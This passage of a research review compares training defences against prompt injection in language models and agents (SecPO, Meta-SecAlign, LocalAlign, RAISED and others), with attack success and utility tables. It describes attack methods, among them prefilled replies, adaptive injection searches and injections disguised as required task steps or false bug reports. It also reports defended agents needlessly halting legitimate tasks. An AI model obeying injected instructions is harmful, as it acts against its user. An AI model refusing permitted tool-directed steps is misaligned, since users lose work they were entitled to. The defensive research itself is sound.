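AttCT is more promising for injections than the attention penalty JaSMin, because it could penalise a head for moving its attention to the injected text. But Gautam and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, didn't test injections. On sycophancy, AttCT cut the effect of the user's suggestion to about 2% of its original size, and the MLP version cut it to 19%. Both did better than BCT. On jailbreaks, AttCT was about as good as ACT.

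The methods that match internal vectors (ACT) or attention (AttCT) failed on attacks that supply the first words of the model's reply. Such an attack raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points. It had no effect after BCT, but still raised compliance by 50 points after ACT and 46 after AttCT. The attacker's words come after the prompt, so the vectors and attention weights at every prompt position are the same with and without them. The loss for ACT and AttCT is therefore zero from the start, and training has nothing to correct.

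The same limit applies to injections. Only shared tokens after the injected text can provide a training signal, so a developer using ACT for an agent would need to apply the loss after each tool result.

### A chosen change

Gautam and colleagues describe all these methods with one general formula, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[ d\big(f_\theta(\tau(x)),\, f_{\theta_0}(x)\big) \Big]$$

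Here $\tau$ is the change to the prompt, $f$ is whatever the developer compares (replies, vectors or attention weights), and $d$ measures the difference. The choice of $\tau$ determines whether the loss favours local smoothness or injection invariance. For injection invariance, the inserted instruction can be any length.

Unlike a limit on the Lipschitz constant, this loss doesn't have to restrict how the model responds to legitimate input changes of the same size. The developer doesn't pair the original email with one that says the meeting has been cancelled, so the model can still change its summary when the facts change.

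However, protection depends on which changes the developer chose. The loss doesn't guarantee safety against every change within a given radius, so the model has to generalise from examples. Shah and colleagues found that their model generalised to the SEP templates, which they never used in training, but not to the trained attacker. A wider choice of examples can help. Mishra and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on injections in both retrieved text and tool results, which reduced its average ASR across several ways of presenting an injection to 13.9%.

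Training on one change can make the model more sensitive to another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to respond calmly when users repeatedly rejected its answers, then gave it biographical facts meant to make it adopt the persona of a violent historical figure. When the facts came before the question, the trained model's answers were safer than the original's, scoring 62.5 out of 100 compared with 52.6. When they came after the question, the trained model scored 48.0 and the original 77.8.

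Consistency training also preserves whatever the model does on the clean prompt, including its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that it suppressed some kinds of bad behaviour but amplified others, especially sycophancy. For prompt injection, the risk comes from requests already in the original data. Phi-3-medium confirmed attendance at a team event because a colleague's email asked it to. If a developer used that email as the clean prompt, the frozen copy would send the confirmation, and training would teach the model to keep doing so.

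The loss rewards stability under typos or rewording only if the developer includes such pairs. Shah and colleagues didn't measure prompt sensitivity, so their experiments don't show whether a model trained to ignore injections also becomes more stable in ordinary use.

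## What do stronger training examples and a different reference model add?

Stronger training examples and a different reference model both make prompt injection less likely to succeed, and they seem to work best together. The reference model is the frozen model that preference training uses for comparison. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues found that an adaptive attack still succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B in 93.7% of cases after standard preference training against injections. Stronger training examples lowered this to 60.9%, and a different reference model lowered it further, to 13.3%.

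### How Meta-SecAlign trains a model

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues build each training example from two ordinary tasks. With the budget email, the steps would be:

1. Take a request to summarise the email, and insert an instruction from an unrelated task into the email's text.
2. Have the original model summarise the clean email. This is the preferred response, $y^+$.
3. Have the original model carry out the unrelated task by itself. This is the rejected response, $y^-$.
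4. Train the model to favour $y^+$ over $y^-$ when it reads the injected email.

The inserted instruction comes at the start of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, it follows a forged reply from the assistant. The earlier SecAlign recipe put every inserted instruction at the end, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained that way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request. The model completed 15.5% of the user tasks, compared with 84.5% when the positions varied in training.

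The source of the responses also matters. The static attack success rate (ASR) on SEP was 36.2% when GPT-5 wrote them, compared with 4.0% when the original model did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difference in style, which leads training to change the model's style as well as its security.

The training loss is that of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+ \mid x_{\text{inj}})} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_{\theta_0}(y^- \mid x_{\text{inj}})}$$

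Here $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and $\theta_0$ is again the frozen original weights. The margin $m$ starts at zero because the two models are identical at first. It grows as training makes the preferred response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were under the original model. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given change in log probability counts.

### Why the reference can preserve the weakness

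Under certain assumptions about how preferences arise, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_{\text{inj}}, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})\big)$$

where $r$ is a reward for good responses. The KL term keeps the trained model close to the original. But both models receive the injected input, and the original often obeys injections. The penalty therefore favours the behaviour that the reward is supposed to remove.

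The best solution to this problem is known exactly:

$$p^*(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) \propto p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x_{\text{inj}})\, e^{r(x_{\text{inj}}, y)/\beta}$$

In the earlier invented example, the original model responds to the injected email by forwarding the invoice with probability 0.70 and writing the summary with probability 0.30. If the reward is large enough to multiply the odds of the summary by ten, those odds rise from 0.43 to 4.3, and the trained model still forwards the invoice 19% of the time.

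### Replacing the reference

Chen and colleagues derive a better reference from two properties that an ideal model would have. An injection would make no difference to it:

$$p_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = p_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

On clean inputs, it would behave exactly like the original:

$$p_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}) = p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

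Together these give

$$p_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Nobody has such a model, but during training nobody needs one. The developer made the injected email by adding text to a clean one, so the original model's probabilities on the clean email are available. Putting them into the DPO loss gives the SecPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+ \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_{\theta_0}(y^- \mid x_{\text{clean}})} \right)$$

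The only code change is to give the frozen model the clean input. In the example, the original model's odds of writing the summary rather than forwarding the invoice are 99 to 1 on the clean email. The same reward raises those odds to 990 to 1, so the trained model would forward the invoice about 0.1% of the time.

Consistency training uses this same reference as its target, so SecPO also regularises the model towards injection invariance. But consistency training stops changing the model once it responds to the injected email as the original model responded to the clean one. SecPO continues to widen the gap between the two responses because its preference term still rewards doing so.

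The equivalence with the KL penalty holds only if the preferences follow a particular random model, and Chen and colleagues state that their training pairs may not follow it. The label in each pair is fixed, so both losses could in principle keep falling as the margin grows without limit. In practice, the more important difference may be how long each example influences training.

### How the new loss reweights examples

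For a single example, the two losses change the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the injection shifts the original model's preference towards the attacker's response:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(y^- \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+ \mid x_{\text{inj}})} - \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(y^- \mid x_{\text{clean}})}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+ \mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

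The SecPO margin is then $m - \beta\Delta$, where $m$ is the DPO margin. The size of the step is proportional to $1/(1+e^{\text{margin}})$, so SecPO multiplies the DPO gradient by

$$\frac{1 + e^{m}}{1 + e^{m - \beta\Delta}}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the injection shifts the original model's preference by $\Delta = 40$ nats, and training has reached a DPO margin of 4. The factor is then $(1 + e^4)/(1 + e^0) = 55.6/2$, or about 28.

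A DPO margin of 4 means training has moved the model's preference by 40 nats, which is only enough to undo the effect of the injection. At that point, the example has under 2% of its maximum influence under DPO, but still has half under SecPO. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, the factor between them can't exceed 2, so most of the difference appears later. If an injection hardly affected the original model, $\Delta$ is close to zero and the two losses treat the example almost alike.

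A higher learning rate wouldn't have the same effect, because it would enlarge every step equally. On Llama 3.1 8B with simple injections, DPO lowered the log probability of the rejected responses to about −400 on average, and SecPO lowered it to about −700. SecPO moved the weights only slightly further from their starting point than DPO did.

### Searching for stronger injections

The other change is to use stronger training examples. Meta-SecAlign's injections come from fixed templates, so its training never includes an attacker who learns from failure. Chen and colleagues first tried a search over embeddings, which took less compute but did not improve on plain text. They then adapted PAIR, which has a language model rewrite an attack repeatedly, to produce stronger injections during training.

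For each training example, eight searches run for 30 rounds each. In each round, an attacker model proposes a new wording of the injection, the current version of the defended model responds, and a judge model scores how far the response follows the injection. The program trains the defended model on the highest-scoring of the 240 attempts. One injection presented an unrelated word puzzle as a final check that the user's programming task required.

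Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors. For Qwen3.6-27B, Chen and colleagues reused the injections found against Llama instead of repeating the search.

### What each change contributed

The table shows the effect of adding the stronger injections and then replacing DPO with SecPO. It includes three adaptive attacks on SEP, none of them used in training. Genetic search keeps a pool of candidate injections and has a language model write new ones based on the most successful. TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites and drops the weak branches. Both make up to 800 attempts per test item. PISmith trains a separate attacker model by reinforcement learning and makes ten attempts. Utility is the average score on six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics.

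| Model | Training | Static ASR | Genetic ASR | TAP ASR | PISmith ASR | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 98.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO, stronger injections | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SecPO, stronger injections | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 47.5% |
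| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | DPO, stronger injections | 5.5% | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecPO, stronger injections | 1.8% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 89.1% |

Static attacks would have shown almost none of this improvement, because they already succeeded less than 3% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. After training with stronger injections and DPO, their success rate even rose slightly on both models.

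Under genetic search, training on the stronger injections cut the rate on Llama by a factor of 3.1, and the new loss cut it by a further factor of 2.4. On Qwen the factors were 1.5 and 4.6. The stronger injections may have helped Qwen less because the search had optimised them against Llama, which would make them weaker against Qwen.

Chen and colleagues don't report how SecPO trained on simple injections fares against these three attacks, so we can't tell from the table how much the new reference would achieve by itself. The three attacks also resemble the training attack in that they use language models to write readable text and improve it from feedback. Replacing DPO with SecPO helped less against GCG with full access to Llama's weights, lowering the success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The rate rose slightly, from 9.7% to 10.6%, against an attack that imitates the tokens separating the user's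 message from the data.

### Results for agents, and the attacks that remain

The training examples contain no tool use, but the protection carried over to agents. Genetic search with up to 800 attempts succeeded in 78.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases against the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B, only slightly less than the 81.3% against the original. Against the SecPO version it succeeded in seven cases, or 8.8% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). The interval is wide, but even its upper end is far below the Meta-SecAlign result. Chen and colleagues didn't run this attack on the intermediate version, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the examples and how much from the loss.

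DTaP, a larger benchmark of agents, uses fixed injections. On 1,838 of its cases, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against SecPO and 45.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Injections close in meaning to the user's task succeeded more often, at 12.3% against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. In one of these cases, the user asked for a medical diagnosis and the injection asked for a plausible but wrong one.

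Chen and colleagues examined the seven successful AgentDojo attacks and 140 successful DTaP attacks. Many of these attacks presented the attacker's request as a step that the user's task required. For example, a user asked the model to repair a Python installation, and according to a project's documentation, the tests would pass only after someone added code with weak encryption. The model repaired the installation and added the code. In 75 of the 140 DTaP attacks, the model completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

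Attackers could also leave out the instruction. A false bug report might lead an agent to install a malicious package without asking it to. Injection invariance gives no protection here, because the agent is supposed to respond to bug reports.

### An invariance target with weaker and stronger examples

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applies the related idea of on-policy consistency training to prompt injection, and shows how much the training injections matter even when the training target is right. For each token of the model's own reply, training compares the model's probability with the probability given by a frozen copy of the original model that reads the clean input. The token becomes more likely if the frozen copy's probability is higher, and less likely if it is lower.

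Peng and colleagues wanted feedback on each token because a model often does both the user's task and the injected one. It might write a good summary of the budget email and then forward the invoice. A single score for the whole reply doesn't show which part was wrong, but feedback on each token can encourage the summary and discourage the forwarding command.

On Qwen3.6-27B, the PISmith attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 61.2% against a reinforcement-learning method that scores whole replies. These figures suggest that the SecOPD model is robust, although its training injections were the same simple kinds that Meta-SecAlign uses.

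Genetic search succeeded in 86.7% of cases when Chen and colleagues ran it against a model trained with SecOPD on its original examples. When they substituted their stronger injections and kept the method and the rest of the data the same, the rate fell to 34.4%. PISmith's success rate fell from 9.0% to 0.4%, and the rate on DTaP fell from 48.4% to 15.5%.

The table brings together the genetic-search results for Qwen3.6-27B.

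| Training method | Simple injections | Stronger injections |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 93.7% | 60.9% |
| SecOPD | 86.7% | 34.4% |
| SecPO | Not reported | 13.3% |

The SecOPD row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the method is designed for models that reason before answering, and reasoning was switched off in this test. But the pattern is fairly clear. An invariance target with simple examples left the model almost as exposed as DPO did, and DPO with stronger examples left it vulnerable in most cases. Only the methods that combined an invariance target with stronger examples brought the attack success rate below 50%.

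As with consistency training, the penalty covers only the pairs in the training data. This limitation probably also contributed to ACT's failures under adaptive attack. A developer therefore needs a wide enough range of training injections as well as a suitable penalty.

PISmith and genetic search also produced very different results against the same defence. PISmith's attacker learned from 100 examples in another data set and then had ten attempts at each new item, while genetic search could refine its injection up to 800 times for each item. A success rate of 9.0% for one adaptive attack doesn't imply a low rate for another.

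### Injections that ask for something similar

Searching for better wording for the injections takes a lot of compute. *LocalAlign* estimates that adding a GCG-style search to its training would take about 31,900 GPU-hours, while ordinary fine-tuning took 2.5 hours on two GPUs. It changes the injected requests themselves instead of searching for better wording.

Suppose a user asks whether a forecast is for a sunny day, and the right answer is "True". A typical Meta-SecAlign injection might be an instruction to multiply two numbers, with "98" as the rejected response. The model can easily learn that "98" is wrong without learning to ignore instructions in the data. A LocalAlign injection would be a question about whether the forecast suggests rain, with "False" as the rejected response. This response has the right format and fits the subject, so the model has to identify which question the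 user asked.

Training has three stages:

1. The model goes through Meta-SecAlign training, so that it already tends to follow the user.
2. A language model writes a new injection for each example. It must be the same general type of task as the user's and use the same data, but need a different answer.
3. The model trains on these injections with DPO, and the examples it finds hardest get a larger $\beta$.

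For example $i$, let $m_i$ be the log probability of the right response minus that of the rejected one, and let $\mu$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of this gap within the batch. The weight is

$$\beta_i = \beta_0 \exp\left(\lambda \tanh \frac{\mu - m_i}{s}\right)$$

With $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, an example one standard deviation harder than average gets a $\beta$ of 0.21, and an example one standard deviation easier gets 0.05. The hyperbolic tangent keeps $\beta$ between 0.037 and 0.27.

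"Local" here refers to the distance between responses. The injection can change the input by any amount, unlike in local smoothness. The rejected response must also be the answer to an inserted instruction. Otherwise, training might penalise legitimate changes, such as when a new forecast changes the correct answer from "True" to "False".

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), questions about scientific papers (Qasper) and agents with tools (InjecAgent). Each figure is for the most successful of several fixed attack templates. In the "imitated markers" rows, the attacker also searches for tokens whose embeddings resemble those of the real message markers.

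| Attack | Training | HotpotQA | Qasper | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | None | 74.0% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| Templates | Meta-SecAlign | 44.0% | 45.0% | 13.5% |
| Templates | LocalAlign | 8.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitated markers | None | 78.0% | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| Imitated markers | Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 56.0% | 6.4% |
| Imitated markers | LocalAlign | 23.0% | 9.0% | 0.0% |

Meta-SecAlign does much worse here than on SEP, where its rate under the same templates was zero. The injections in both SEP and Meta-SecAlign's training data are unrelated to the user's task, so a low rate on SEP is weak evidence that the model resists injections that resemble the task.

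The new examples account for a good part of the gain. In LocalAlign's experiments, replacing them with ordinary SecAlign examples raised the template rates to 24.0%, 27.0% and 21.5%. With the new examples but equal weights, the rates were 20.0%, 20.0% and 1.2%. The evidence for the weighting is less convincing, since two simpler versions of it did no better overall than equal weights on the two question-answering sets.

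LocalAlign still outperforms Meta-SecAlign under stronger attacks, but its protection is weaker. PISmith's average success rate over HotpotQA and Qasper was 65.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% against LocalAlign. The success rate of GCG with imitated markers fell from 2.40% to 0.48% on AlpacaFarm's 208 tasks, a difference of only four cases.

LocalAlign hardly helped when attackers planted false information rather than instructions. These attacks succeeded in 60.0% of cases with no defence, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign.

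### The same injection in different places

Training injections can also vary in how they reach the model. Mishra and colleagues' rates of 18% for follow-up messages and 53% for retrieved documents come from six versions of a small Qwen model trained only on attacks in follow-up messages.

The model solves a school-level maths problem, receives hostile text, and then answers the problem again. An attack succeeds if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. Some attacks give explicit instructions, while others offer a false solution or a supposedly verified answer, so this measure is broader than prompt injection as defined in this report.

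Their method, TRACER, samples the form of presentation during training and combines reinforcement learning with a stability penalty. The reward depends on the final answer, the validity of the reasoning, whether the model keeps statements from its original solution, and whether it changes its mind only for good evidence, with a small penalty for length. The stability penalty applies to key tokens of the original solution. If $p_t^0$ and $p_t^{\text{att}}$ are the model's distributions for token $t$ before and after the attack, and $z_t$ is the original token, the penalty is

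$$\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^0 \,\|\, p_t^{\text{att}}\big) - (1-\alpha) \log p_t^{\text{att}}(z_t)$$

It applies only if the original answer was right and the new text is invalid. Without this condition, the model would learn to keep its mistakes and ignore useful corrections.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the fall from 65.5% to 6.1% on retrieved documents came in three steps. Training on hostile documents with a reward for the right answer alone lowered the rate to 21.3%, which was most of the reduction. The fuller reward lowered it to 13.8%, and the stability penalty accounted for the rest. The last step is one of the few direct tests of adding such a penalty while keeping the kind of attack the same. The penalty helped, but the tests used only about 160 problems, so the difference is roughly a dozen attacks.

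The full method lowered the success rate of explicit injections from 77.5% to 2.3%. Attacks written with the defence in mind still succeeded 23.8% of the time across the different kinds of hostile text.

The protection depended on where the training attacks appeared. The model trained on documents still had a rate of about 26% for tool results and for messages from other agents. Training on tool results gave more even rates, from 15.0% to 20.2% across all four forms. Training on both documents and tool results gave an average of 13.9%, the lowest for a model of this size, and a rate of 5.2% for attacks in documents. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 9.4% after one pass of training on documents alone, so larger models may generalise better from one form to others.

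### Injections in images, audio and video

An attacker can also hide instructions in a picture or a recording. SecPO gave some protection against such attacks without training on images. An adaptive attack that writes text onto pictures succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, depending on the attacker's goal, and in no cases against the SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B.

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, trained on such injections directly. Their method resembles SecOPD, but the frozen model receives the attacked file with the injection replaced by a white patch in an image, silence in a recording or black frames in a video. This keeps the file's length and layout the same, so the model being trained doesn't have to imitate a response to a file of a different shape. When the frozen model received the original clean recording instead, the trained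 model resisted the attacks equally well, but its error rate in transcribing ordinary speech was 22.1% rather than 8.8%.

No attack in the tests succeeded against the trained models. On attacked audio, the trained 3-billion-parameter model answered the user's question with 60.1% accuracy, close to the original model's 60.6% on clean audio. ARGUS, an earlier defence that steers the model's internal vectors, stopped nearly every attack, but accuracy with it was only 33.1%.

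Hong and colleagues also measured injection invariance directly. They compared the model's next-token distributions with and without the injected sound, and averaged the KL divergences in both directions. The result was 6.26 nats for the undefended model, 5.15 for ARGUS and 0.0095 for their own method. The injection still had a large effect on ARGUS's output, which its near-zero attack success rate alone would not have revealed.

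Hong and colleagues tested every defence against the same attacks and didn't test adaptive ones. Their method also requires knowing during training exactly which part of the file to erase, which would be difficult if an attacker mixed the injection with content that the user needs.

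## What does the added robustness cost in accuracy and usefulness?

Training against prompt injection needn't lower a model's benchmark scores, but some methods leave the model reluctant to act on what it reads, even when the user's task depends on it. A defence can have any of four costs without the others:

- lower accuracy on benchmarks
- drift, meaning changes in how the model responds to ordinary prompts, whether or not the answers get worse
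- legitimate tasks that the model leaves unfinished
- extra computation, either during training or with every request.

### The classical trade-off

The idea that robustness reduces accuracy comes largely from research on image classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved it for a simple artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each item has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, and each of $d$ weak features has a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

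With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sign of the weak features' average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is $+1$, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

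Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this choice. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary items can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data doesn't help, because ordinary accuracy and robustness conflict in the task itself. However, when data was scarce, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy on images of handwritten digits. This is consistent with the higher scores that SMART and JacHess produced on small datasets.

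*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change the answer. The paper's method, TRADES, adds a penalty for the second part:

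$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x+\delta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ pushes the decision boundary away from the data, but may increase the error on clean inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that also uses unlabelled inputs. For these, the penalty compares the new model's output on the altered input with a target, which is an ordinary model's output on the clean input. Consistency training and SecPO later used the same kind of target to defend against prompt injection.

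A model can also be too stable. Suppose the budget email says the committee has approved the travel budget, and the user asks whether they can book flights. Adding "not" takes four characters, counting the space, and reverses the correct answer. A model that always gives the same answer after any four single-character edits must be wrong about one of the two emails.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this problem with images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made changes small enough that a classifier's prediction was proven to stay the same, yet people said the altered images belonged to a different class. Defences against ordinary adversarial changes made classifiers less accurate on these images.

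These results concern stability under every small change, so they don't prove that invariance to injections must reduce accuracy or usefulness, but a similar conflict can arise. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the general problem as reliance on features that help prediction in normal conditions but become unreliable when conditions change. Instructions in third-party text can be such a feature for an agent. They are often useful, such as a website's instruction to log in before paying, but an attacker can also write them.

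### Drift in ordinary responses

RAISED, the consistency training method for agents from Dhouib and colleagues, aims to prevent drift directly. It works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents a task, with working tools and a program that checks for success, and then solves it.
2. In a separate call, the frozen copy writes injections for some of the tool outputs, without seeing the user's request.
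3. A trainable copy reads either the clean or the injected version, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the frozen copy's probabilities on the clean version.

If $q_i$ is the frozen copy's distribution for token $i$ and $h'_i$ is the clean or injected text up to that token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

BCT trains on one sampled reply, whereas this loss uses the probabilities of the 256 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together. Half of the examples contain injections and train the model to respond as it would without them. The other half are clean and keep the model close to its original behaviour.

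To measure drift, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B in three ways on the same 5,000 injected examples: supervised fine-tuning on fixed responses, DPO, and RAISED's loss, which they call self-distillation. They then took 500 science, trivia and school-level maths questions, without tools or injections, that the original model had answered correctly. They fed the original model's answers to each trained model and compared its next-token distribution with the original's at every position. The table gives the average KL divergence per token, in nats.

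| Training | Original from trained | Trained from original | Original from trained, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |

In the forward direction (original from trained), self-distillation caused 44 times less drift than supervised fine-tuning and 29 times less than DPO. It also left the most likely next token unchanged at 99.3% of positions. If the same rates held for answers sampled from the original model, the log probability of a 100-token answer would fall by an average of 4.4 nats after supervised fine-tuning, 2.9 after DPO and 0.1 after self-distillation.

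Self-distillation's low figure is partly expected, because its loss penalises the same divergence on clean inputs. The result still shows that the effect carries over from tool use to ordinary questions. Drift isn't necessarily harmful, since a model can reword an answer without making it worse. Dhouib and colleagues don't claim to have shown that drift reduces utility.

They also explain why DPO can change more than a developer intends. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small training step of size $\alpha$ changes the log probability of the preferred response by about

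$$\alpha \big( \|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^- \big)$$

If the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses overlap enough, the preferred response becomes less likely. The loss still falls because the rejected response's likelihood drops more. The same could happen with SecPO, since its gradient for each example points in the same direction as DPO's.

### Tasks left unfinished

In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to change a password, and a tool responds by emailing a verification code. The original model reads the code from the inbox and changes the password. A defended model stops and asks the user for the code, although its instructions are to complete the task without further help.

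The researchers give seven example tasks for Gemma, none of which contains an injection. The original model and the RAISED version completed all seven. A version trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe left four unfinished, and one trained with supervised fine-tuning completed none. On four similar tasks with Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model, the Meta-SecAlign version left two unfinished and the supervised fine-tuning version completed none. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the counts don't show how common it is.

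The likely cause is that training examples with injections repeatedly teach the model not to follow directions in tool outputs, while few examples teach it to follow legitimate ones. RAISED therefore steers the frozen copy towards inventing tasks that depend on legitimate directions. For instance, an error message might name the correct record to use, or an action that seems complete might need a further step.

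Many benchmarks would not detect this loss of usefulness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, and each task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent needs. The tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily life, and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Combining them with attacker goals gives 560 security cases.

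Some defences that do well on AgentDojo stop agents from completing any tasks on AgentDyn. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data. With CaMeL, the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDyn was zero for all four models tested, but none of them completed any tasks. The ProtectAI filter reduced GPT-4o's ASR from 37.8% to 0.9%, but it also reduced task completion from 53.3% to zero.

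Li and colleagues considered Meta-SecAlign the most practical of the ten defences they tested. The 70-billion-parameter version completed 55.0% of tasks with an ASR of 9.0%, compared with 10.0% and 11.9% for the original Llama model. Training on injections is unlikely to have taught the model enough about shopping and GitHub to explain the gap in completed tasks, so the original may have had trouble formatting tool calls. That would also have made it fail at the attacker's tasks, so the small difference in ASR would understate how much the training protects the model.

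### How much utility RAISED keeps

The table shows Dhouib and colleagues' results on both benchmarks. Utility is the share of tasks a model completes when there is no attack, and the figures for the trained versions are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Training | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
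| Gemma 4 12B | Meta-SecAlign | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | None | 48.5% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Meta-SecAlign | 50.2% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | RAISED | 50.2% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 88.7% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 88.7% | 1.9% | 70.0% | 1.5% |
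| Qwen3.8-27B | RAISED | 87.3% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 0.1% |

Meta-SecAlign and RAISED gave Gemma almost the same protection, but Gemma completed about ten fewer of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with Meta-SecAlign and one fewer with RAISED. RAISED also increased the share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%, because the injections no longer diverted the model from its tasks. The loss of utility depends heavily on the model, however, since Meta-SecAlign didn't reduce Qwen's utility on either benchmark.

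All these attacks are static. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, but in most configurations its attacker never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count PISmith's failure as evidence of robustness.

RAISED and Meta-SecAlign differ in both training data and loss. To separate the effects of the two, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma on several combinations of data and loss. They report attack success rates for every version except the one without steering, and each of these versions averaged below 2.5% on both benchmarks. Utility varied widely.

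| Training data | Loss | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-use dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2% | 17.5% |
| Existing tool-use dataset | DPO | 79.1% | 48.6% |
| Existing tool-use dataset | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 55.5% |
| Model's own tasks, without steering | Self-distillation | 80.8% | 56.7% |
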